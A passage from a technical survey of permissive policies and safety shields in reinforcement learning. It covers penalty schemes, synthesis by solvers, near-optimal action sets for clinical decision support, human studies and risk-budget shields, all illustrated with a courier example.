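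The choice of penalty can decide which of the courier's two solutions is better. The first one disallows c, and the second disallows a.

| Penalty scheme | {a, b} with {d, e} | {b} with {c, d, e} |
|---|---|---|
| static, 1 for each action | 1 | 1 |
| dynamic, 1 for each action | 0.6 | 1 |
| static, 2 for a and 3 for c | 3 | 2 |
| dynamic, 2 for a and 3 for c | 1.8 | 2 |

The dynamic figures for the first solution are lower because the courier reaches s1, where that solution removes c, with probability at most 0.6. It always visits s0, where the second solution removes a. In the last two rows, the second solution has the lower static penalty and the first has the lower dynamic penalty, although the charges are the same.

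Dräger and colleagues use both static and dynamic penalties. For a phone application that shows stock prices, they set higher static penalties on the two most efficient data sources at each moment. The result always leaves the application at least two sources, in case one fails, and still meets its limit on response time. For a cloud service, they use dynamic penalties to keep as many options as possible for placing programs on preferred machines. The expected penalty is 0.01 or less, because the restrictions apply only in unlikely runs.

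Counting allowed actions is the simplest measure, and is equivalent to static penalties of 1. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) maximises this count for models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. All compliant policies must meet the specification for every probability in the range. In the paper's example, a robot can move fast, or at medium speed in two stages, and must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. Both actions are allowed if each probability is uncertain by 0.05 either way, but only the fast action is allowed if the uncertainty is 0.1. Knowing less about the environment can therefore reduce what a designer may permit, even when the environment is the same.

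A permissive policy with the highest count cannot be enlarged, since adding another safe action would raise the count. But a policy that cannot be enlarged may not have the highest count. If the courier had another action in s0 with the same effects as a, the first solution would allow five actions and the second still only four, yet neither could be enlarged. Huynh and colleagues also note that several permissive policies may tie for the highest count, as the courier's two solutions do without the extra action.

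### Why randomised sets can allow more

Dräger and colleagues also let the permissive policy choose the allowed set at random. Suppose the courier may take a or b in s0. On arrival in s1, a coin toss decides whether it may choose from {c, d, e} or only from {d, e}. In the worst case it takes a, then c when it can and d otherwise. Its risk is

0.6 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3,

which is exactly the limit. The rule disallows c only half of the time, so its static penalty is 0.5 if each action counts for 1. No safe permissive policy with fixed sets has a penalty below 1. Dräger and colleagues prove in general that randomised sets can achieve penalties that fixed sets cannot, and that two different sets per state are always enough.

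Junges and colleagues allow randomisation in another way. In their general definition, the permissive policy lists probability distributions over actions, and the agent chooses one of them. The designer could add to {d, e} the mixture from the earlier example, which takes c with probability 5/6 and e with probability 1/6, because it keeps the risk after a at exactly 0.3. The courier may then take c, but only as part of this mixture.

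But randomised sets can leave the designer without a best solution. Dräger and colleagues describe an agent that can wait or leave and must leave eventually. If the rule forbids waiting with any positive probability at each step, the agent is certain to leave eventually. A smaller probability gives a lower static penalty, but if the probability is zero, the agent may wait forever. The penalty can therefore come as close to zero as the designer likes without reaching it. With fixed sets, a best solution always exists if there is any safe one, because the number of candidates is finite.

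### Computing a permissive policy

A designer can easily check whether a permissive policy is safe by deleting the disallowed actions from the model and computing the highest risk of any policy that uses only the remaining actions. Finding the most permissive safe policy is much harder. Dräger and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for both kinds of penalty, with fixed or randomised sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof translates the knapsack problem into this one. The knapsack problem asks which items to pack when each has a weight and a value and the total weight is limited.

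Junges and colleagues express the search as a list of constraints. They pass it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. For each state and action there is a variable y(s, a), which is true if θ allows a in s. For each state there is a number p(s) between 0 and 1, which bounds the risk from that state. The constraints are:

1. p(s0) ≤ λ
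2. for every state s, y(s, a) is true for at least one action a
3. p(s) = 1 for every bad state s
4. for every state s and action a, if y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′)

The first line states the risk limit, and the second ensures that the agent always has an action available. The third sets the risk in a bad state to 1. The fourth makes p(s) at least as large as the risk after each allowed action. If θ allows several actions, p(s) must be at least as large as the risk after the riskiest one, so the constraints account for every combination.

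If every action in the courier example is allowed, line 4 requires p(s1) ≥ 0.6 because of c, and then p(s0) ≥ 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 because of a. This contradicts line 1. Making y(s1, c) false lowers the bound on p(s1) to 0.4 and the bound on p(s0) to 0.24. Making y(s0, a) false instead leaves p(s1) at 0.6 or more, but p(s0) may again be as low as 0.24. The solver may return either solution, or one that allows fewer actions, because the list does not require it to allow as many as possible.

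Junges and colleagues therefore add actions one after another until no more can be added. The result may depend on the order. Starting from b and e, for example, adding action a rules out adding c later, and vice versa. They also alternate between computing permissive policies and learning, adding constraints that exclude policies the agent has already tried.

Dräger and colleagues instead use mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For a risk limit, y(s, a) becomes 0 or 1 and the fourth line becomes

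p(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′) − (1 − y(s, a)).

If y(s, a) is 0, the right-hand side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. The program minimises the penalties. Its solver finds successively better solutions, so a designer who runs out of time can stop early with one that is correct but perhaps not the most permissive.

Requirements to achieve something need extra constraints. Suppose the agent must reach a goal with at least a certain probability, and p(s) is now a lower bound on that probability. In a state where the agent can stay forever, the constraint is p(s) ≤ p(s), which holds even for p(s) = 1, even though the agent may never reach the goal. Dräger and colleagues rule out such false solutions by adding variables that ensure a state has a positive value only if the agent cannot put off collecting a reward forever.

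Computation time depends heavily on the model and the solver. For a model of a futures investor with 21,593 states, Dräger and colleagues needed 2.2 seconds to find a single suitable policy and 209 seconds to find the most permissive set. A second solver had not finished after five minutes. For a larger model of team formation, with 96,666 states, the faster solver took under 4 seconds. A more recent method by Huynh and colleagues handles models with hundreds of thousands of states.

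### Actions in states the agent never reaches

A permissive policy can allow the most actions and still leave the agent hardly any choice. Junges and colleagues observed that highly permissive solutions often let the agent reach only a small part of the model. The solver can allow every action in the states the agent no longer reaches, because these actions add no risk.

Suppose the courier also has an action f in s0 that leads straight to the goal, and five more actions in s1 that are certain to end in the bad state. The limit is still 0.3.

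| Allowed in s0 | Allowed in s1 | Total number allowed |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, f | d, e | 5 |
| b, f | c, d, e | 5 |
| f | all eight | 9 |

The third permissive policy has by far the highest count, but a courier that follows it can only choose f and never reaches s1, where the other eight actions are available. This policy also has the lowest total under dynamic penalties of 1 for each action, at 2 compared with 3.6 and 3 for the others. Actions in s1 add no penalty once s1 is unreachable, but keeping the agent away from s1 then incurs a smaller penalty than letting it go there under restrictions.

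Junges and colleagues suggest counting only states that the agent can actually reach. This is difficult to build into the search because reachability depends on the permissive policy that the solver is still computing. When they tried to guide the solver towards such solutions, it became drastically slower. Huynh and colleagues report their results only for reachable states with at least two available actions, but their program still maximises the count over all states.

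## Can a set of permitted actions be defined by being nearly optimal?

A designer can also limit how much return a permissive policy may lose, instead of limiting its risk. Milani Fard and Pineau developed this idea for decision support, where a computer suggests actions and a person, such as a doctor, chooses. An ordinary policy names one treatment at each step, which leaves the doctor no choice. Yet the best few treatments often work about equally well, and the doctor may know things that the model omits, such as the patient's history, the cost of a drug or the side effects the patient would tolerate. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore offer the doctor a set of actions in each state. They call this a "non-deterministic policy", and later authors call it a "set-valued policy".

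### Judging a set by its worst use

The doctor may choose any action in the set for any reason, so Milani Fard and Pineau judge a permissive policy θ by the lowest expected return that such choices can produce:

Q^θ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^θ(s′)

V^θ(s) = min over a in θ(s) of Q^θ(s, a).

These are the equations for optimal values with a minimum in place of the maximum. A designer can therefore solve them with standard methods by deleting the disallowed actions, reversing the sign of every reward, finding the optimal values and then reversing the sign of those values.

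The permissive policy is ε-optimal if

V^θ(s) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s) for every state s.

With ε = 0.05, someone who always picks the worst permitted action still gets at least 95% of the best expected return, from any state. The condition makes sense only if V* is never negative. If V*(s) were −10, the right-hand side would be −9.5, which no policy can achieve.

Adding an action to a policy θ never raises its worst-case value, since the worst of the old choices remains available. An ε-optimal policy is non-augmentable if adding any further action would make it no longer ε-optimal.

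### Two concessions that do not combine

In an example without discounting, a person first chooses x or x′ in s0 and then y or y′ in s1. Action x gives a reward of 10 and x′ gives 9.2, while y gives 10 and y′ gives 9.6. The best return is 20 from s0 and 10 from s1. With ε = 0.05, the worst-case return must therefore be at least 19 from s0 and 9.5 from s1.

| Allowed in s0 | Allowed in s1 | Worst case from s0 | Worst case from s1 | ε-optimal? |
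|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 20 | 10 | yes |
| x, x′ | y | 19.2 | 10 | yes |
| x | y, y′ | 19.6 | 9.6 | yes |
| x, x′ | y, y′ | 18.8 | 9.6 | no |

Choosing x′ loses 0.8 and choosing y′ loses 0.4. Each loss alone is within the tolerance of 1, but their sum of 1.2 exceeds it. The second and third policies are both non-augmentable, and the designer has to pick one of them, just as the courier's designer had to give up either a or c under a risk limit.

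The test Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s) accepts both x′, which is worth 9.2 + 10 = 19.2, and y′. Like the test that checks each action's risk separately, it assumes that the agent makes the best choices afterwards.

The error grows with the length of the task. Suppose there are ten steps, each worth up to 10. With k steps left, V* is 10k, so a 5% test accepts an action that loses up to 0.5k. An agent that loses the full 0.5k at every step passes the test each time but loses 0.5 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 27.5 out of 100 in total.

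With ε = 0, there is no loss to add up. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) proves that for safety objectives, where the aim is to minimise the probability of reaching a bad state, any controller that takes an action with the optimal value in every state is optimal.

### The conservative policy

Milani Fard and Pineau also define a stricter test that does allow the designer to consider actions one at a time. The conservative policy contains every action that satisfies

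R(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s).

The left-hand side is calculated as if later choices will use up the whole tolerance. In the example, x passes because 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5, which is above 19, and x′ fails because 9.2 + 9.5 = 18.7. Both y and y′ pass because they yield more than 9.5. The conservative policy is therefore {x} with {y, y′}.

There is only one conservative policy, because it includes every action that passes a test, and that test depends on the model and V* but not on which other actions the designer permits. There can be several non-augmentable policies, because whether an action can be included depends on which others are.

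An earlier paper, *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2008), says it is easy to show that every non-augmentable ε-optimal policy includes the conservative policy. The later paper repeats this and explains that adding the conservative policy to any ε-optimal policy keeps the result within the bound.

The example shows that this is false. The policy that permits {x, x′} in s0 and {y} in s1 guarantees 19.2, and adding y′ would reduce that to 18.8. The policy is therefore non-augmentable, yet it lacks y′, which belongs to the conservative policy. The argument does not account for the effect of an added action on earlier states. Adding y′ lowers the worst case in s1 from 10 to 9.6, which is acceptable in s1 itself, but x′ is acceptable in s0 only if s1 guarantees at least 9.8.

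The paper's own example happens not to reveal the error. It is a chain in which the first two states each offer an action worth 0 and one worth −3, and the third offers actions worth 100 and 99. The conservative policy allows both actions in the third state and only the better one in each of the first two. If the total must be at least 95, a policy can also allow the worse action in one of the first two states, but not in both, because the total could then fall to 93. This gives two non-augmentable policies, and both include the conservative one.

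The mistake affects one of their two algorithms, a search that starts from the conservative policy, adds actions and, they say, returns the largest ε-optimal policy. Suppose s0 had a third action, x″, that also gave a reward of 9.2. The largest ε-optimal policy would be {x, x′, x″} with {y}, which has four actions and guarantees 19.2. The search would start from {x} with {y, y′}, be unable to add x′ or x″, and stop at three actions. If it started from the optimal policy, {x} with {y}, it would find all four in this case. Their other algorithm, a mixed-integer program that maximises the number of permitted actions, avoids the problem because it does not start from the conservative policy.

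### How much choice a small tolerance buys

Milani Fard and Pineau first tried both algorithms on randomly generated models with five states, four actions per state and γ = 0.95. In one model, the largest policy grew from five actions to eight as ε rose from 0 to 0.03. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of state-action pairs for both algorithms, though more slowly for the search. A larger ε also slowed the search, because more combinations stayed within the bound.

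They then built a model from a randomised trial with over 4,000 patients who received up to four successive treatments for depression. The state was the treatment step and the patient's score on a symptom scale, divided into four ranges. There were 19 treatments, and the reward was 1 for remission and 0 otherwise. The next table shows how many treatments the policy offered at the second step.

| Symptom score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.02 |
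|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing time (seconds) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 118.7 |

The tolerance is relative, so if the best plan gave a 50% chance of remission, ε = 0.02 would guarantee at least 49%, provided that the estimated model is right. Giving up that one percentage point would allow a choice of two to four treatments. This experiment did not involve doctors, but Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that a doctor could read the whole table as a guideline, using the columns with smaller ε when relying more on the system and those with larger ε when relying more on their own judgment.

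### Do people choose well from such sets?

Since trials with doctors are expensive, Milani Fard and Pineau tested people on a web game. Players had ten clicks to reach as many pages containing a target word as possible in a version of Wikipedia for schools. Each click on a word triggered a search, and the game opened one of the top eight results at random. The researchers modeled the game with 20 page topics as states and 20 sets of keywords as actions. They estimated the transitions and rewards from 200,000 moves by a computer player.

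The experiment compared the computer's optimal policy, people playing without help, and people who saw words highlighted by a permissive policy with ε = 0.1. Four of the seven target words had enough players for their results to be reported.

| Target word | Computer | People alone | People with hints | p-value for the effect of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
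| military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

The numbers are average pages found. For the first three words, people with hints did better than people alone or the computer alone. For "animal", the computer played much worse than people did, and its hints made no significant difference. No group saw hints from the optimal policy alone, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a choice from the benefit of any hints. People could also ignore the highlighted words, so the game did not test what happens when they must stay within the set.

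A larger study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), did enforce the sets. In it, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a forest fire on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, the player chose a burning square to extinguish. A trained agent scored the burning squares, and the player could select only those whose scaled score, after a small random boost, was within ε of the best. With the best value of ε, around 0.1, players earned 29.65% more reward than people without help and 2.31% more than the agent alone. The agent alone was already much better than unaided people, so most of the gain over them came from ruling out poor choices.

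Straitouri and colleagues chose ε based on how well people performed with it. They used one value for all states and did not limit how much a player can lose by choosing badly from every set. Their method suits a game, where average performance matters, but it gives a weaker guarantee than ε-optimality.

More choice does not always improve decisions. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people whom the system allowed only one action decided faster and more accurately than people allowed two, four or six, but felt less autonomous. Accuracy and speed did not differ significantly among the larger sets. Offering several actions can improve performance only if the person can sometimes choose better than the system's top suggestion.

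### Learning the sets from experience

Milani Fard and Pineau's algorithms need a model of the environment. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, learn the sets directly from experience. They keep the definition of ε-optimality, writing ζ for ε, and look for a permissive policy that satisfies

θ(s) = {a : Q^θ(s, a) ≥ (1 − ε) V*(s)}.

The policy θ appears on both sides of the equation because Q^θ depends on what θ permits later. If the agent can never return to a state and no reward is negative, the equation has exactly one solution, which can be found by working backwards from the end. In the earlier example, θ permits both y and y′ in s1, which guarantees 9.6 from there. In s0, x is then worth 19.6 and x′ only 18.8, so the solution is {x} in s0 and {y, y′} in s1.

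This policy is the same as the conservative one here, but the two can differ. If y′ gave a reward of 9.9, s1 would guarantee 9.9 and x′ would be worth 19.1, so x′ would pass. Under the conservative test, s1 would still be worth 9.5 and x′ would fail. The method also does not always find the largest policy, because it fixes the permitted actions in later states first. On a chain of five states with ε = 0.03, it permitted two actions per state on average, while the mixed-integer program found a policy with 2.25.

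If the agent can return to earlier states, there may be no solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. In a state next to the goal, going right earns 1. If the agent goes left instead, it can come back and then reach the goal, for a discounted return of 0.81. This is above the required 0.8, so θ should permit going left. But once it does, the agent may go back and forth forever and earn nothing, so going left no longer qualifies.

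Their algorithm first learns V* with ordinary Q-learning. Then, whenever action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q^θ(s, a) towards

r + γ min Q(s′, a′),

where the minimum covers the actions in s′ that currently meet the threshold. If none does, the algorithm uses the highest value in s′ instead. They prove that the estimates converge under the same two conditions, given enough experience of every action. Outside those conditions, the method usually settled in their tests when γ and ε were small, but not always: on a five-state chain where the agent could move backwards, it failed to settle at ε = 0.2. On an eight-by-eight grid, it kept within the limit for small ε, whereas the separate test on Q* broke it for values below 0.04.

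Their clinical test used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages organs. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to get 25 treatments. The only rewards were 100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died in hospital. With ε = 0.05, half of the states had more than one permitted treatment, and healthier states had more permitted treatments on average.

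| Policy | First estimate of value | Second estimate of value |
|---|---|---|
| estimated optimal policy | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| permissive policy, ε = 0.05 | 84.3 | 89.7 |

For comparison, the treatments that the patients received had an average return of 73.1. The two estimates come from different statistical methods for judging a policy from records of other decisions. The permissive policy loses about 8% of the optimal value by the first estimate, which exceeds the 5% tolerance, and about 3% by the second. Both estimates assume that the doctor spreads choices over the permitted treatments, so neither measures the worst case. The proof also does not cover this task, because the reward for death is negative. Where V* was negative, the algorithm reverted to the ordinary update for the best action.

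Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, avoid the problem with negative values by allowing a loss of up to ε times the magnitude of the best value. Their method learns from past clinical data by working backwards from the last treatment. They apply the tolerance at only one stage, because applying it at every stage would increase the number of candidate plans exponentially. They trained the method on 500 simulated cancer patients with monthly chemotherapy decisions and tested it on 5,000 others. Even with ε = 0.9, the resulting plans had almost the same combined effect on tumour size and toxicity as the optimal plan. Yazzourh and Moodie take this as a sign that many plans are about equally good. The results may also be similar because each plan still chooses the action with the highest value according to its own estimates.

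Other recent work replaces the worst case with a statistical guarantee. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) study single treatment decisions. They keep every treatment whose upper confidence bound reaches the highest lower bound, much as action elimination does. The set contains at least one optimal treatment with a chosen probability, but it may also contain poor ones, so they judge it by the average outcome under a model of how doctors choose from it, for instance at random or in line with past prescriptions. In a test on trauma records, their preferred version left the decision about a massive transfusion to the doctor in 15% of cases. Estimated survival under all their methods was close to that under the doctors' own decisions.

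*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) covers tasks with many steps, such as recommending a series of products. Its target set contains every action whose optimal value is within a fixed amount ε of the best. This definition again tests each action separately, so losses can accumulate across steps. Tang and colleagues show that with such a test the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε for γ = 0.9.

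### What near-optimality does for safety

ε-optimality constrains only a policy's return, so harm counts only through the rewards, as it does under exact optimality. In the courier example, ε = 0.05 requires a return of at least 2.85 in s1 and 3.61 in s0, which again leaves only a and c. The safe action e qualifies only when ε reaches 1, at which point every other action does too.

With a large enough penalty for entering the bad state, e is the only permitted action in s1 for any ε. But rewards often omit some harms. The reward in the sepsis study depended only on survival, although Tang and colleagues note that excessive doses can have severe side effects. The learned policy sometimes treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that both options led to similar outcomes. The permitted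 set does not exclude the high doses, so the doctor has to notice if they would cause needless suffering.

Even when the reward measures the most important harm, the tolerance can permit more of that harm than the best action would cause. Suppose the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the best treatment saves 90% of patients. With ε = 0.05, the doctor may choose a treatment that saves 85.5%, which means 45 more deaths per 1,000 patients. A designer who finds that unacceptable can choose a smaller ε or set a separate limit on the risk of death.

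## How much return does an agent lose by keeping to permitted actions?

An agent that keeps to permitted actions can earn less than the best possible return for two reasons. The safety specification may rule out the policy with the highest return, or the permitted set may exclude policies that the specification allows. A better shield can recover only the return lost for the second reason.

To keep the two apart, let V_λ be the highest expected return from s0 of any policy with a risk of at most λ. Let best(θ) be the highest expected return of any policy that complies with a safe permissive policy θ. The total loss of a compliant policy π that the agent has learned then splits into three parts, none of them negative:

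V*(s0) − V^π(s0) = [V*(s0) − V_λ] + [V_λ − best(θ)] + [best(θ) − V^π(s0)].

The first bracket is the return lost to the specification, the second is the return lost to the permitted set, and the third is the return the agent has not yet learned to obtain.

Suppose the courier's risk limit is 0.3, the designer allows b in s0 and c, d and e in s1, and the agent has so far learned the policy (b, d). V*(s0) is 3.8 and V_λ is 3.5, as derived below. The best compliant policy, (b, c), returns 1.2, and (b, d) returns 0.4. The agent therefore loses 0.3 of return because of the specification, 2.3 because of the permitted set and 0.8 because of incomplete learning.

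Enlarging a permitted set never lowers the best return available within it, because every policy that complies with the smaller set also complies with the larger one. When neither set contains the other, their best returns can differ even if they allow the same number of actions. With λ = 0.3, for example, the courier's designer can allow {a, b} with {d, e} or {b} with {c, d, e}. Each option allows four actions, and no action can safely be added to either, but the best returns are 2.6 and 1.2 respectively.

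### When the specification allows no risk

With a risk limit of zero, the permitted set need not cost anything. The safe actions in the maximal safe set Ω* include every action that a safe memoryless policy can take, so the best safe return remains available. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to collect it without knowing that a filter is there. They define a filtered MDP, which is the original model with a perfect filter φ built into it:

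P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),

R_φ(s, a) = R(s, φ(s, a)).

In this model the agent may propose any action, and the filter ensures that the action's effect is safe. The theorem assumes that a perfect, unchanging filter exists and that every episode starts in Ω*. It also assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, that the rewards are bounded, and that γ is below 1. Three claims follow from these assumptions.

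1. The agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converges on the filtered one, as long as its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original MDP.

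Here ε is an amount of return, not a percentage as in ε-optimality.

The first claim follows from the definition of a perfect filter, and the second from the fact that the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. For the third, Oh and colleagues compare the one-step calculation that determines the optimal values in each model:

max over a ∈ A(s) of [R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) V(s′)]

= max over a ∈ A_safe(s) of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

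The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions as a ranges over all actions. When γ is below 1, the Bellman optimality equation has only one solution, so both models have the same optimal values. A policy also has the same return in the filtered MDP as when it is run through the filter in the original MDP, because the executed actions are identical.

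For the courier, a perfect filter replaces c and d with e. The theorem assumes discounting, but the same calculation works here because an episode ends after at most two actions. In the filtered model, (a, c), (a, d) and (a, e) all return 2, the best return at zero risk. The agent may well settle on (a, c), which is harmless while the filter is running. Without the filter, that policy has a risk of 0.36, so the third claim holds only for the policy and filter together.

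Oh and colleagues present the theorem as correcting the misconception that enforcing safety limits an agent's performance. The theorem does so only when performance is measured against the best safe policy. Compared with the best policy overall, safe or not, the courier still loses 1.8 out of a return of 3.8, and no filter can recover any of that without allowing some risk.

Their experiments used a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In one task the car drives to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it follows a circle as fast as it can. A square wall surrounds the area in both. They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, with five runs per method. They compared the two filters described earlier, one using a learned estimate of safety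 and one simulating a stop, with two unfiltered methods: SAC with episodes that end at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

On the goal task, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On the circle task, the agent whose filter simulates a stop learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than all the others, again without violations. Its advantage must come from learning, because an unfiltered agent can also follow any safe policy and so its best available return is at least as high. Oh et al. suggest that driving fast around the circle often ends at the wall, and that the filter prevents these unproductive attempts.

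The step counts exclude the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy behind both filters, although a designer can reuse that policy for other tasks with the same dynamics and bad states. Neither filter was perfect. The one that simulates a stop also blocks safe actions if the fallback policy cannot halt the car within 100 steps, so the theorem does not guarantee the best safe return here. The results suggest that such unnecessary blocking reduced return only slightly in these tasks.

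When a filter is stricter than necessary, the same proof shows that the agent can still reach the best return among the policies the filter allows. How much return it loses depends on which actions the filter blocks. Also blocking b would not lower the courier's best return, since the best zero-risk policy uses a, but blocking a would reduce it from 2 to 0. Oh and colleagues therefore advise training and deploying with the most permissive safe filter. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, similarly proves that an agent can still learn the best policy that obeys a rule when the rule depends on past events, such as the three-second rule for the water tank's valve.

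### Searching through permissive policies

A positive risk limit makes the problem harder, because there may be several safe permissive policies and none that contains every safe policy. The designer cannot tell in advance which one contains the most rewarding behaviour, so Junges and colleagues try them one after another. Their agent minimises costs that it discovers only by acting, though it knows a lower and an upper bound on each beforehand. Each round of this search has four steps.

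1. A solver computes a safe permissive policy that does not contain the policies already tried.
2. The agent explores within it by Q-learning, starting from overly optimistic estimates so that it tries many actions. It learns their costs and finds the cheapest compliant policy.
3. The program computes the cheapest policy in the whole model, safe or not, using observed costs where it has them and lower bounds elsewhere. No safe policy can cost less than this.
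4. The search stops if the agent's policy is cheap enough for the designer, or if its cost equals the lower bound, which proves that it is the best. Otherwise, the program excludes the policy and starts another round.

The program excludes a policy π by adding the condition that y(s, π(s)) is false in at least one state, so π no longer complies with the next permissive policy.

The courier collects rewards, so the lower bound on cost becomes an upper bound on return. Suppose the courier knows beforehand that every reward lies between 0 and 4, and the first permissive policy is {b} with {c, d, e}. The courier learns (b, c), which returns 1.2. It has never taken a, so the upper bound is 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 and the search continues. In the second round, {a, b} with {d, e} yields (a, d), which returns 2.6. The courier now knows all the rewards, and the upper bound falls to 3.8, the return of the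 unsafe policy (a, c). The best safe deterministic policy cannot reach this bound, so comparing returns with the bound can never show that the search is finished. The program has to rule out the three remaining safe policies, which it can do by calculation, without sending the courier out again.

Junges and colleagues tested a prototype on three kinds of task. In the first, a robot crosses a grid using as little fuel as possible while avoiding a janitor. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill follows a line and is more likely to stray too far from it at higher speeds. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must stay in contact over two unreliable channels, though communicating takes far more energy than moving.

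| Task | States | Risk limit | Best cost after round 1 | Last reported round | Best cost then | Lower bound then | Lowest safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 2 | 88.6 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Line, smaller model | 455 | 0.01 | 717.1 | 13 | 716.5 | 715.9 | 716.0 |
| Line, larger model | 625 | 0.12 | 968.2 | 8 | 966.7 | 965.6 | 966.0 |
| Explorer, smaller grid | 823 | 0.08 | 113.3 | 3 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 54.5 |
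| Explorer, larger grid | 1,495 | 0.12 | 163.1 | 7 | 78.2 | 0.42 | 72.9 |

For the janitor task, the first permissive policy already contained the best safe policy, but the search could not prove this because the lower bound stayed at 84. Computing a second permissive policy took more than twice as long as computing the first and did not improve the best cost found or the lower bound. On the line tasks, one round came within 0.3% of the lowest safe cost.

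The explorer's first permissive policies were much worse, with costs more than twice the lowest safe cost. After the last reported rounds, the costs were still 5% and 7% above that minimum. The lower bound was uninformative because it ignores safety, and an explorer that never communicates uses very little energy. Junges and colleagues suggest computing a bound that accounts for safety, using methods that check cost and safety together.

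Junges and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the best safe policy, because in the worst case it goes through every safe policy, and there can be an enormous number of them. The prototype considers only deterministic policies, so for the courier it would stop at 2.6. They note that randomised policies can do better but are harder to compute.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Each of these permissive policies fixes in advance which risks the agent may take in which states. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave that decision to the agent. They add a number q to the state, which acts as a risk budget: the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still incur from there. It starts at λ. At each step, the agent chooses a probability π(a) for every action and a budget α(s′) for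 every possible next state. The choice must meet two conditions:

Σ π(a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q,

α(s′) ≥ ρ_min(s′) for every s′.

The outer sum runs over the actions and the inner sum over the next states. The first condition keeps the average of the new budgets at or below the current budget. The second gives each next state s′ a budget of at least ρ_min(s′), the lowest risk that any policy achieves from s′, so a bad state always needs a budget of 1.

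This solves the problem of the robot with two crossings, where hurrying causes an accident with probability 0.3 and the risk limit is also 0.3. If the robot hurries at the first crossing, its budget α for the second must satisfy 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × α ≤ 0.3, so α is 0 and the robot has to wait at the second. If it waits at the first crossing, it keeps its whole budget and may hurry at the second.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the state and the budget stays within the risk limit. If the shield uses the exact values of ρ_min, the best of these policies achieves the same return as the best safe policy, even among policies that are randomised or remember the whole path. Remembering the path can matter because later rewards are discounted, while early and late accidents count equally towards the risk. In practice, the shield uses slightly pessimistic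 estimates of ρ_min. The resulting loss of return shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that, under a probability bound, a shield cannot always be safe and also allow every safe policy. Their shield judges each action without knowing what the agent would have done in states it did not reach, whereas a budget makes the agent commit beforehand to how much risk it may take in each state. Their example has a dangerous action in each of two equally likely states and a limit of 0.5. Before the agent knows which state it will reach, it can assign a budget of 1 to either state and 0 to the other. It can therefore take the dangerous action in whichever state it prefers, but not in both.

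The courier starts in s0 with a budget of 0.3. If it takes a, it reaches s1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise the goal, which needs no budget. It can therefore carry 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 into s1. There it takes c with probability p and e otherwise. Action c leads to the bad state with probability 0.6, so p must satisfy 0.6p ≤ 0.5 and can be at most 5/6. Setting p = 5/6 gives the randomised policy from the start of the report, which returns 3.5.

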